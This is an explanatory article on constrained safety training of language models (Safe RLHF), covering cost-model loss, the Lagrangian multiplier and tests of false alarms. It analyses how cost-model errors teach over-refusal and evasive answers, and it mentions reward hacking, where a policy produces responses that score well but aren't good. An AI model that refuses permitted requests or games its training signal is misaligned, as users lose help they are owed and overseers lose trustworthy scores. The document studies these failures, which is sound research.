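# When a Learned Harm Cost Is Wrong: False Refusals, Evasive Answers and Missed Harms in Constrained Language Model Training

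## How a language model is trained under a harm-cost constraint

Constrained safety training fine-tunes a large language model to make its answers as helpful as possible while keeping their estimated harmfulness below a limit. A reward model scores each answer for helpfulness and a cost model scores it for harm, both trained on human judgements. The main method of this kind is Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University released in 2023. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the Safe RLHF objective as standard and reuses Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models.

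A cost model can assign a high cost to a harmless answer, or a low cost to an empty or harmful one. Training makes answers that score well more likely, so these errors lead the language model to refuse questions it should answer, give vague answers, or give harmful advice that the cost model failed to penalise. Misspecification is the usual term for the underlying gap between what the cost model scores and the harm its designers meant to limit.

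### Tuning on human preferences

A language model first learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers, after which it can hold a conversation. We can think of the model as a policy, a rule that gives every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.

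Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two stages, which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set out in their standard form. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model $R$ learns from these choices under the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

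$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(y_w,x) - R(y_l,x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead for $y_w$ gives about 88%. In the second stage, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward the higher-scoring responses. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Optimising the reward alone degrades the text, so developers subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the initial fine-tuned model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

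In this standard version, annotators must express everything they care about in a single preference. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response declines and mentions the law, while the other begins to describe the planning and state of mind required. The second answers the question better but is much more harmful. An annotator who must pick one has to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the next annotator may decide differently. The reward model then learns a blend of these judgements that nobody chose or can adjust afterwards. Safe RLHF collects judgements of helpfulness and harm separately, so developers can set the trade-off during training.

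### Two rankings and a label

The labelling scheme comes from a sibling project at the same university, and *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. The model being trained writes several responses to each prompt (three to six in Safe RLHF). Every two of these form a pair, so five responses make ten pairs.

Annotators first check each response against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, privacy violation, self-harm and child abuse, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They judge the question and answer together, so a response that agrees with a bigoted remark is unsafe, but one that rebuts it can be safe because the rebuttal removes the risk.

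Annotators then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When ranking for helpfulness, they set law and morality aside and, following the guide, treat a more detailed and workable reply to a question about a crime as more helpful. When ranking for harmlessness, they consider only safety and must place any response labelled safe ahead of any labelled unsafe. For the serial-killer question, the two rankings are therefore in opposite order, and one response is labelled safe and the other unsafe.

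The team trains two scorers on these data. Both start from LLaMA-7B, an openly available language model with seven billion parameters. The team replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number. It trains the reward model on the helpfulness rankings, using the Bradley–Terry rule above, and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the labels. People disagree about some of these judgements and the scorers reproduce them imperfectly, so the scores contain errors before reinforcement learning begins.

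### The cost model's loss

One convention is easy to trip over. In a harm comparison, the "winner" $y_w$ is the more harmful response. A high cost is bad, and the response with the higher cost wins. The label $s$ follows the same direction, with $+1$ for harmful and $-1$ for harmless. For each pair, Dai and colleagues train the cost model $C_\psi$ (where $\psi$ stands for its weights) to make this loss small:

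$$-\log\sigma\big(C_\psi(y_w,x)-C_\psi(y_l,x)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C_\psi(y_w,x)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C_\psi(y_l,x)\big)$$

The first term ranks the two responses and shrinks as the cost of the more harmful one rises relative to the other. The other two terms use the harm labels and shrink as the costs of harmful responses move above zero and those of harmless responses move below it.

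Invented scores for the serial-killer pair illustrate the loss. The planning advice is $y_w$, with $s_w=+1$, and the refusal is $y_l$, with $s_l=-1$. If the cost model gives the advice 2 and the refusal −1, the three terms are roughly 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which total 0.49. Swapping the two scores raises the total to 6.49. Training adjusts the cost model's weights to lower the loss across the dataset.

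The label terms are needed because rankings don't determine which score should count as zero. The ranking term depends only on the difference between two scores, so 12 and 9 satisfy it as well as 2 and −1. A scorer trained only on rankings could identify the worse of two responses without indicating whether either was acceptable. Dai and colleagues set the zero point by imagining, for each prompt, a response $y_0$ exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and giving it a cost of zero. Labelling a response unsafe then means judging it more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(C_\psi(y,x))$. Labelling it safe means judging it less harmful, which has probability $\sigma(-C_\psi(y,x))$. The label supplies the outcome of the comparison, so nobody has to write $y_0$, and all three terms are Bradley–Terry comparisons.

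Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the ranking and label terms conflict. When both responses in a pair are safe, the ranking term still pushes the score of the slightly riskier one upward, and they give an example with five responses in which a safe one ends up above zero. They attribute this partly to $k$ responses producing $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. That count does not match the loss as Dai and colleagues write it, which includes two label terms for every comparison. The terms also don't contradict each other in principle, since five safe responses could score −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 with every order and sign correct. A conflict is more plausible when the scorer cannot spread its scores freely. Dai and colleagues do add a small penalty on large scores in their second and third rounds of training, and when scores are squeezed together,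 the riskiest of several safe responses is the most likely to score above zero by mistake.

### From every response to the average

With both scorers in hand, the team can state what it wants from the policy. The goal is the highest expected reward, on condition that no response to any prompt has a positive cost:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_\phi(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_\psi(y,x)\le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y$$

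The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts from the training set and responses that the policy writes to them, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. Reinforcement learning has no practical way to enforce the condition. A policy gives some probability to an astronomical number of responses, and training only ever samples a few of them. So Dai and colleagues replace it with a condition on the average:

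$$J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C_\psi(y,x)\big] + d \le 0$$

The average cost must not exceed the threshold $-d$, so a larger $d$ makes this condition stricter. The team set the threshold at 0 in its first round of training and at −3 in the next two.

The second condition is much weaker than the first. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. The response to one has a cost of −10 and the response to the other a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which is below a threshold of zero, even though the second response is unsafe according to the cost model. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. A stricter threshold of −3 would rule out their example, but the pair would pass again if the first cost were −12.

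Under the label terms, a cost of −10 means that annotators would almost certainly call a response safe, not that the response does ten units of good. A very safe answer to one user does nothing for another user who received a dangerous one. Averaging the costs nevertheless lets a policy offset dangerous replies with very safe ones.

### How the multiplier rises and falls

To train under the averaged condition, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrangian, the standard device for turning a constrained problem into one with a variable penalty. Write $J_R(\theta)$ for the average reward. The problem becomes

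$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. For any fixed $\lambda$, the policy learns to maximise $R-\lambda C$. The implementation divides this by $1+\lambda$, so a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal weight, and a multiplier of 4 gives cost four fifths of the total weight. The KL penalty enters both the reward and the cost, so after the division its strength stays the same as $\lambda$ shifts the balance between helpfulness and harm.

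Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The policy writes a batch of responses and the two scorers rate them. A running average of recent costs then serves as the estimate of $J_C$. The policy takes a PPO step on the combined score, and the multiplier moves by the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $k$ counts the updates. If the average cost is above the threshold, $J_C$ is positive and the multiplier grows. If the average is below the threshold, the multiplier shrinks. Take a threshold of −3, a step size of 0.04 and a multiplier of 1. An average cost of −1 breaks the limit by two points and lifts the multiplier to about 1.08, while an average of −5 lets it fall to about 0.92.

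Working with the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive and makes the response to a violation depend on the multiplier's current value. A two-point violation that raises a multiplier of 1 by 8% raises a multiplier of 0.1 by less than 1%, so the penalty is slow to return after a long stretch of compliance.

Other versions of the method use a simpler rule. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general form, which moves the multiplier in the direction of the violation and resets it to zero if it would turn negative. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, add a step proportional to the estimated cost and also cap the result. In every variant the multiplier responds only to the average cost, which doesn't show which responses produced it or whether their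 scores were right. If the cost model overstates the harm in a batch of harmless answers, the multiplier rises just as it would for a batch of dangerous ones, and the harm cost then gets more weight on every prompt in training.

### What the constraint guarantees

Suppose training ends with the average cost under the threshold. The guarantee concerns the learned score. Du and colleagues keep the two things apart in their notation, writing $c^*$ for the unknown true cost of a response, and with their symbol the gap takes one line:

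$$\mathbb{E}[c^*] = \mathbb{E}[C_\psi] + \mathbb{E}[c^*-C_\psi]$$

The constraint controls the first term on the right. The second term is the cost model's average error on the responses that the trained policy writes, and nothing in the training loop measures it. The error is negative when the cost model overstates harm and positive when it understates harm, so errors can cancel and the average can be small even when individual errors are large.

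The error can also grow during training, because the policy moves toward responses unlike those the annotators saw. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their scorers are accurate only within a certain range, and that prolonged training against fixed scorers can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy produces responses that score well but aren't good. They compare versions of the policy from different stages of training to find one that has learned enough without over-optimising, and they collect new labels for each of their three rounds.

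Stronger mathematical guarantees do not remove the problem. Chittepu and colleagues add a statistical test on held-out prompts and release a model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost stays within the limit. Their theorem bounds the chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit, but the cost is still the learned $C_\psi$, and they assume that prompts in use resemble prompts in training. They also train their cost model on rankings alone, without the label terms, so its zero point is not tied to anyone's judgement of what is safe. Du and colleagues' theorem does refer to the true cost, but it needs human labels on the new policy's responses during training, and its bound is looser where the preference data cover the possible responses thinly. The "true" cost is also just whatever cost governs the annotators' choices, so it excludes harms they overlook.

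Later methods mostly change how the trade-off is enforced. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and another that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method does not change the language model's weights and applies the reward–cost trade-off while the model generates text. An error in what counts as harmful can affect any of these methods.

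### False alarms, evasive answers and misses

A false alarm is a harmless response that the cost model, or a model acting as judge, marks as harmful. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a user writing a novel asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The reply describes no technique. It says that this cannot be done without a lockpick and tells the user to call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model still marks the exchange as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that the model reacts to terms such as "lock picking" whatever the context. They are promoting a rival cost model and picked the example themselves, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. Researchers use the term pseudo-harmful prompt for a benign request that is worded like a dangerous one, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process. If harmless answers to such prompts carry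 a high cost, the policy can lower its average cost by refusing to answer. The result is over-refusal, in which the policy refuses requests that it should have answered.

An evasive answer avoids the request through vagueness, deflection or generic warnings, without openly refusing. For example, a user might ask whether it is safe to drink wine while taking a common painkiller, and the model might reply that medicines affect people differently, that alcohol carries risks and that a professional can advise. This reply poses no risk in any of the 14 categories, so the correct label is safe and a well-trained cost model will score it below zero. A reply can be labelled safe even if it does not answer the question. In one of the labelling guide's worked examples, a question about the events of January 6th receives a muddled account of a Ukrainian election, and the exchange is labelled safe because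 the mistake does not involve safety, law or morality.

The guide offers some protection against empty replies by ranking a bare refusal, which it compares to a non-stick pan, as less safe than a reply with advice, facts and moral guidance. But the same instruction could also favor a reply full of warnings. Apart from this instruction, only the reward model discourages evasion, and its influence shrinks as the multiplier grows. Suppose a direct answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 0.5, and a vague one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. The direct answer has the higher combined score with a multiplier of 0.5 (2.75 against 2), but the vague one does with a multiplier of 1 (3 against 2.5).

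A miss is a harmful response that the cost model or a judge marks as safe. Misses are most likely for kinds of harm that the labels never named. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of used solvent through a storm drain without attracting attention, and the model gives practical steps. None of the 14 categories in *BeaverTails* mentions environmental damage. The successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has 19 categories, including environmental damage, cybercrime, mental manipulation and dangers to public health. The old scheme may still have covered some of these harms, since its guide listed hacking under financial crime, and a careful annotator might have filed the solvent response under unethical behaviour. But a cost model learns from examples, and annotators have less reason to look for a harm that has no category of its own. *BeaverTails* acknowledges that its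 categories might not cover every harm and that some of them, including child abuse and animal abuse, had few examples.

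## Labelling harm and testing the cost model for false alarms

The categories annotators use can omit real harms or include harmless text. Dai and colleagues use 14: hate speech and offensive language; discrimination; violence and incitement; financial and property crime; privacy violation; drugs, weapons and banned substances; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexually explicit content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. Most of these describe conduct that hurts someone, but a few are broader. The description of controversial topics covers any discussion of a divisive subject or a political ideology, so an annotator who applied it literally could label a fair summary of the abortion debate unsafe. A response must pass all 14 categories to be labelled safe, so one overly broad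 category is enough to create false alarms.

Annotators can judge the request, the response or both together. If they judge only the request, every reply to a question about bomb-making gets the same label, so declining does not lower the policy's cost. Annotators who see only the response cannot tell whether a reply such as "yes, that would work" is harmful. Labelling the pair, as in Safe RLHF, avoids both problems. But a cost model trained on pairs still has the question as part of its input. If most training responses to questions about murder are unsafe, the model can fit most of those labels by giving a high cost to any response to such a question, including a refusal.

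Intent is harder to label, because a novelist and a burglar may type the same words. Annotators can consider the user's apparent purpose or ignore it. In Certifiable Safe RLHF, which includes a rival cost model, Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's stated purpose. They leave intent to future work.

Safe RLHF's labelling mostly leaves out severity. An insult and a recipe for nerve gas both get the label +1. The harm rankings add some information, but they only compare responses to the same prompt, so a high cost is weak evidence of how much damage a response could do. The successor dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, adds three levels of severity.

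### Agreement and accuracy

About 200 people applied to be annotators for Dai and colleagues, and 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of the labels in every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of those they checked.

Annotators agreed with one another much less often, 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Dai and colleagues cite these figures as a reason to collect the two judgements separately. They compare the safety figure with agreement on a preference, so it probably measures agreement on the harm rankings, not on the safe or unsafe labels. On a ranking, two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

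This level of agreement limits how well any scorer can match the annotators. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more common answer with probability $p$. Two annotators then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.6653 when $p$ is about 0.79. A scorer that always predicted the more common answer would match a single annotator about 79% of the time, or less often if some comparisons are harder than others. The cost models' ranking accuracy is not far below this limit.

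| Cost model (Dai and colleagues) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the more harmful response higher | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Puts the response on the correct side of zero | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The team trained the unified model on all three rounds and used it only for evaluation. The drop in the second row after round 1 does not necessarily mean that the later models were worse. From the second round, the researchers added prompts written to break the current policy. That policy was already safer, so clear-cut harmful replies were probably rarer and borderline ones more common. The team also began penalising large scores in the second round. These accuracies combine false alarms and misses, so they don't show which was more frequent.

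### When harmful responses become rare

An accuracy of 86% can lead to very different results depending on how many responses are harmful. On Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training.

If the cost model is right 86% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses, then in a set of 1,000 responses of which 25 are harmful, it would flag an average of 21.5 harmful responses and 136.5 harmless ones. Of those 158 flags, 86% would be false alarms. At the start of training, when 531 of every 1,000 responses are harmful, the same cost model would flag about 457 harmful responses and 66 harmless ones, so only 13% of its flags would be false alarms.

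The examples assume equal accuracy on both classes because Dai and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for each. But any imperfect scorer will produce some version of this shift. As the policy becomes safer, a larger share of the remaining positive costs belongs to harmless answers, and the policy can reduce those costs only by changing the answers. For half of the flags to be correct in the first example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 14% to about 2.2%.

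### A test by the makers of a rival

Pandit and colleagues report far more false alarms than this. Their own cost model is a classifier built on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a language model already tuned for safe conversation. They trained its last six layers and a new output layer on 2,500 question–answer pairs labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. They deliberately included harmless answers that contain alarming words.

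They generated responses to 1,000 prompts from their test set with a Safe RLHF policy and with their own policy, and ran both cost models on the responses, which people then checked. They also used XSTest, which has 250 benign prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 harmful prompts. Finally, they used 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, after retraining their classifier on Safe RLHF's training data.

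| Test (Pandit and colleagues) | Safe RLHF cost model | Rival classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy, 1,000 responses: marked safe | 94 | 786 |
| Of these, people agreed | 86 | 714 |
| Rival policy, 1,000 responses: marked safe | 230 | 898 |
| Of these, people agreed | 217 | 842 |
| XSTest score, Safe RLHF policy's responses | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| XSTest score, rival policy's responses | 0.32 | 0.96 |
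| Safe RLHF test data: 466 safe responses passed | 44 | 444 |
| Safe RLHF test data: 534 unsafe responses caught | 534 | 526 |

People confirmed at least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe, but the cost model classified at most 86 of the safe responses as safe. The cost model's false-alarm rate on this set was therefore at least 88%.

Pandit and colleagues also show individual examples, scored between 0 and 1, and appear to treat anything above 0.5 as unsafe. The Safe RLHF cost model assigns 0.598 to an explanation of how forensic laboratories detect poison, 0.719 to an account of how deepfake videos are made and detected, 0.586 to a list of ways to kill time at an airport, and 0.724 to advice on how to crush the competition at a bake sale. The rival classifier scores all four below 0.5.

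The scorer seems to react largely to the user's question, though Pandit and colleagues blame keywords for the high scores. Some of the highest scores went to refusals. When a user asks for a good place to commit a murder, a reply that declines and suggests seeking help gets 0.985, and a refusal to explain how to beat up a spouse gets 0.830. Neither reply contains much that could alarm a careful reader.

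If a false alarm raises the cost of the answer but not of the refusal, the policy can lower its cost during training by refusing. If it raises both equally, refusing that prompt doesn't lower the cost, although the higher average cost can still raise the multiplier.

### Problems with the evidence

Most of these tests favor Pandit and colleagues' method. The 1,000 prompts come from the same collection as their classifier's training data. They also report 98% accuracy, but on a held-out set of only 48 examples.

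The XSTest score has a more serious flaw. It gives 70% of the weight to benign prompts and 30% to harmful ones:

$$0.7\times\frac{\text{correct on benign prompts}}{250}+0.3\times\frac{\text{correct on harmful prompts}}{200}$$

On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, the Safe RLHF cost model gets 18 of the benign prompts and 14 of the harmful ones right. A scorer that flags almost everything could get so few of the harmful prompts right only if "correct" there means that it marked the policy's refusal as safe. In that case, marking a response safe counts as correct for both kinds of prompt, so a scorer that approved every response would get a perfect 1.0, and the measure would detect false alarms but not misses. Human judges scored 0.89 and 0.92 on the two sets of responses, so the rival's higher scores of 0.91 and 0.96 may partly reflect responses that it should have flagged.

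The low pass rates are also hard to reconcile with the Safe RLHF policy's training, which explicitly lowered the cost model's average score, to a threshold of −3 in the second and third rounds. If 906 of 1,000 responses from such a policy scored above zero, the other 94 would need an average below about −32 to meet that threshold. Prompts that differ from those used in training could explain part of the gap. But 230 of the rival policy's responses to the same prompts passed, more than twice as many as from the policy trained to lower this cost model's score.

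Distribution shift, meaning that test data differ from training data, is one possible explanation. Pandit and colleagues' prompts include role-play, indirect requests and other disguises that the Safe RLHF cost model may rarely have seen. But distribution shift cannot easily explain the result on Safe RLHF's own test data, where the cost model was right on only 578 of 1,000 examples. Pandit and colleagues found 422 false alarms there, while even the lowest accuracy that Dai and colleagues report, 84.54%, would mean only about 155 errors per 1,000 examples, counting both false alarms and missed harms.

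A misplaced cut-off fits that result better. The cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses and nearly all the safe ones, which is what happens when a model ranks responses well but its cut-off is too low. Safe RLHF's scores can be any real number, and the cut-off is zero. Converting them to a scale from 0 to 1 with the function $\sigma$ moves the cut-off to 0.5, and a different conversion would need a different cut-off. Giving the cost model inputs in a different format from the one it was trained on could also shift its scores.

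A cut-off error can't explain why some of the published examples are in the wrong order, because moving the cut-off changes which responses pass but not how they rank. The refusal to help with a murder scores 0.985, higher than the 0.839 for a response that people labelled unsafe. People also judged 8 of the 94 Safe RLHF policy responses that the cost model passed to be unsafe, and a strict but accurate scorer should have passed fewer unsafe ones. The most likely explanation is that the cost model does produce false alarms on unusual prompts, but a problem with the scale made them look far more common than they are.

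One check could separate the two causes without using a cut-off. It pairs every safe response in the test data with every unsafe one and counts how often the unsafe response has the higher raw score. A result near 100% would mean that the scorer works and the cut-off is wrong, and a result near 50% would mean that the scorer cannot tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

The rival classifier also raises false alarms if intent matters. The response that scored 0.839 answers a question about how citizens in a dystopian story could smuggle information past surveillance, and it suggests secret codes, messages hidden in art, and private networks. A writer would find this ordinary and fairly vague, but the labellers called it unsafe and the rival classifier gives it 0.994. Yet the labellers called the explanation of deepfakes safe, although it describes how the technology works. It is difficult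 to consistently apply a rule that any information with a possible malicious use is unsafe.

### Whether rankings make safe answers look unsafe

Pandit and colleagues also blame the ranking term, which they say can push the riskier of two safe responses above zero.

Their example has a very safe response with its score fixed at −0.9, and a second response that is also safe but slightly riskier, with score $C_2$. They assume that five responses produce ten comparisons but only five labels. The part of the loss that depends on $C_2$ is then

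$$-10\log\sigma(C_2+0.9)-5\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

The first term rewards a high $C_2$ and the second a low one. They balance when

$$10\,\big(1-\sigma(C_2+0.9)\big)=5\,\sigma(C_2)$$

At $C_2=0.1$, the left side is about 2.7 and the right side is about 2.6, so the best score is slightly above 0.1 and the scorer would mark a safe response as harmful.

In the published loss, with its two label terms per comparison, ten comparisons give the second response ten label terms:

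$$-10\log\sigma(C_2+0.9)-10\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

The tens cancel, leaving $1-\sigma(C_2+0.9)=\sigma(C_2)$. Since $1-\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z)$, we get $-(C_2+0.9)=C_2$, so $C_2=-0.45$. The response stays on the safe side of zero however many comparisons there are.

The same reasoning applies to any number of safe responses, as long as the scorer can set each score freely and the labels and rankings are consistent. Every ranking term and label term pushes the safest response's score, $C_1$, down, so it ends below zero. If the next safest response had a score of exactly zero, its label term would push the score down with a strength of 0.5 per comparison. The ranking term would push it up with a strength of $\sigma(C_1)$, which is less than 0.5 because $C_1$ is negative. The second score therefore also ends below zero, and the argument repeats for the third and the rest. The penalty on large scores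 pulls them toward zero but cannot move them past it.

A real cost model can still score safe responses above zero, because it computes all its scores with the same weights and because annotators make contradictory judgements.

Their second example appears to reverse a sign. They enter the safe response as the "winner" of the comparison, but in Safe RLHF's harm comparisons the winner is the more harmful response. The safe response scores −0.916 and the unsafe one 2.609, which is the correct order. They report a Safe RLHF loss of 12.212 and take this as evidence that the loss penalizes a scorer that is already right. With the two responses in the right places, the ranking term is 0.03 and the label terms add 0.41, for a total of 0.44. Even with the responses reversed, their formula gives 3.96, not 12.212.

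Experiments on dropping the rankings have had mixed results. Dai and colleagues tried using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost and found that it made the policy harmless much less effectively than their combined cost model did. Pandit and colleagues replaced the original cost model in Safe RLHF's training procedure with their classifier, without the fixed penalty used in their full method. The share of responses that people judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%, and the share judged both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 65.6%. Pandit and colleagues' classifier started from a chat model with some safety training, while Dai and colleagues' cost model started from the plain LLaMA-7B. The improvement may come from that earlier safety training or from the training examples rather than from dropping the rankings.

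### Comparing an answer with a refusal

A test that compares two responses to the same prompt doesn't depend on where the zero point is set. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, RewardBench, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item has a prompt, a response that the scorer should prefer and one that it should reject. The scorer rates each response separately and gets the item right if the preferred one scores higher. The preferred response is a refusal for some prompts and an answer for the 250 benign prompts from XSTest.

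Lambert and colleagues tested the first released versions of Safe RLHF's cost and reward models alongside dozens of other scorers. They apparently counted the lower-cost response as the preferred one, because the cost model's results on harmful requests were near-perfect. The table also includes ArmoRM, the highest-scoring model on the benchmark at the time.

| Correct choices, % (Lambert and colleagues) | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | XSTest: should refuse | XSTest: should answer |
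|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 35.2 |
| Safe RLHF reward model | 3.0 | 28.0 | 15.6 | 78.8 |
| ArmoRM | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Random choice | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The cost model gave the answer a lower cost than the refusal for only 88 of the 250 benign prompts (35%). The sampling error is about plus or minus six percentage points, so chance does not explain the result. This supports the milder part of Pandit and colleagues' criticism, and the evidence comes from a team with no competing cost model to promote. It does not confirm that the cost model marks most harmless answers as unsafe, because an answer and a refusal could both score well below zero.

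ArmoRM's result shows that one scorer can favor refusals for harmful requests and answers for benign ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the cost model was never meant to be used alone. Safe RLHF's reward model preferred the answer for 78.8% of the same benign prompts, so the two scorers would often favor opposite responses in training. Which scorer has the larger effect depends on how far apart each one scores the two responses, and on the multiplier.

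Developers can measure this before they train a policy. They need a set of benign prompts that look dangerous, each with a good answer $a$ and a refusal $r$, and they need the scores that both models give to both responses. Because the policy maximises $R-\lambda C$, an answer with both the higher reward and the higher cost loses to the refusal once the multiplier exceeds

$$\lambda^*=\frac{R(a)-R(r)}{C(a)-C(r)}$$

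Suppose the answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, and the refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. The answer's reward is 4 higher, but its cost is 2 higher, so the refusal scores better overall at any multiplier above 2. Training could therefore teach the policy to refuse, even though the cost model correctly scored both responses as safe and would pass an accuracy test on them.

Calculating $\lambda^*$ for every prompt shows how many would shift toward refusal at a given multiplier. Recording the share of good answers with a cost above zero also reveals a misplaced zero point. The test also needs harmful prompts, because otherwise a scorer that gave everything a low cost would look ideal.

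The choice of responses also affects the result. RewardBench uses fixed text, much of it from other language models, and Lambert and colleagues had not yet established how well its scores predict the outcome of training. Pairs sampled from the policy developers are about to train would be closer to what the cost model will score. Developers need to repeat the test during training, because the policy's responses will change and the cost model may make different mistakes on the new ones.

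## Setting the threshold and the penalty weight

The threshold on average cost and the penalty weight determine how much damage a cost model's errors do. The weight can be a fixed number or a multiplier that changes during training.

### When refusing beats answering

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, less a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the best possible policy for this objective:

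$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y,x)-\lambda C(y,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and the sign $\propto$ leaves out a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take an answer $a$ and a refusal $r$ to the same prompt. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the scaling factor:

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(r|x)}{\pi_\lambda(a|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,[C(a)-C(r)]-[R(a)-R(r)]}{\beta}\right)$$

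Training favors the refusal when the exponent is positive, which is the previous section's condition $\lambda>\lambda^*$ in another form:

$$R(a)-R(r)\;<\;\lambda\,\big[C(a)-C(r)\big]$$

The helpfulness lost by refusing must be smaller than the multiplier times the cost saved.

Suppose a good answer has a reward of 4, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. Refusing lowers the reward by 5. If the cost model wrongly gives the answer a cost of +1, refusing lowers the cost by 4, and the refusal scores higher overall once the multiplier passes 1.25. If the cost model correctly gives the answer −2, refusing lowers the cost by only 1, but the refusal still scores higher once the multiplier passes 5. The penalty is linear, so lowering the cost from −2 to −3 improves the overall score as much as lowering it from +1 to 0, even though −2 is already safe.

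Pandit and colleagues select among several sampled responses using a penalty that applies only to the part of each response's cost above the limit. With a limit of zero, the correctly scored answer would receive no penalty and would beat the refusal at any multiplier. The wrongly scored answer would lose to the refusal only at multipliers above 5, because refusing would reduce the penalized cost by 1 point instead of 4.

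The condition gives the direction of the change, but the size of the change depends on $\beta$ and the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives 99 answers for every refusal, $\beta$ is 1, and the answer is wrongly scored +1. At a multiplier of 2, the odds shift toward refusal by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, leaving roughly five answers per refusal. At a multiplier of 3, the factor is $e^7$, or about 1,100, and the policy refuses 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues use a KL coefficient of 0.1, which would make the ideal policy switch from answering to refusing much more abruptly, although a real training run doesn't fully reach that policy.

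The same closed form shows which prompts respond most to a rising multiplier:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[C]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}(C(y,x))\big]$$

Prompts whose possible responses differ widely in cost contribute most to the fall in average cost. If the answer and the refusal are equally likely, the variance in cost is 4 when the answer is wrongly scored +1, and 0.25 when it is correctly scored −2. The false alarm therefore makes the prompt contribute 16 times as much. A policy under pressure to lower its cost will change most on such prompts, whether or not the scores are right.

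### One multiplier for every prompt

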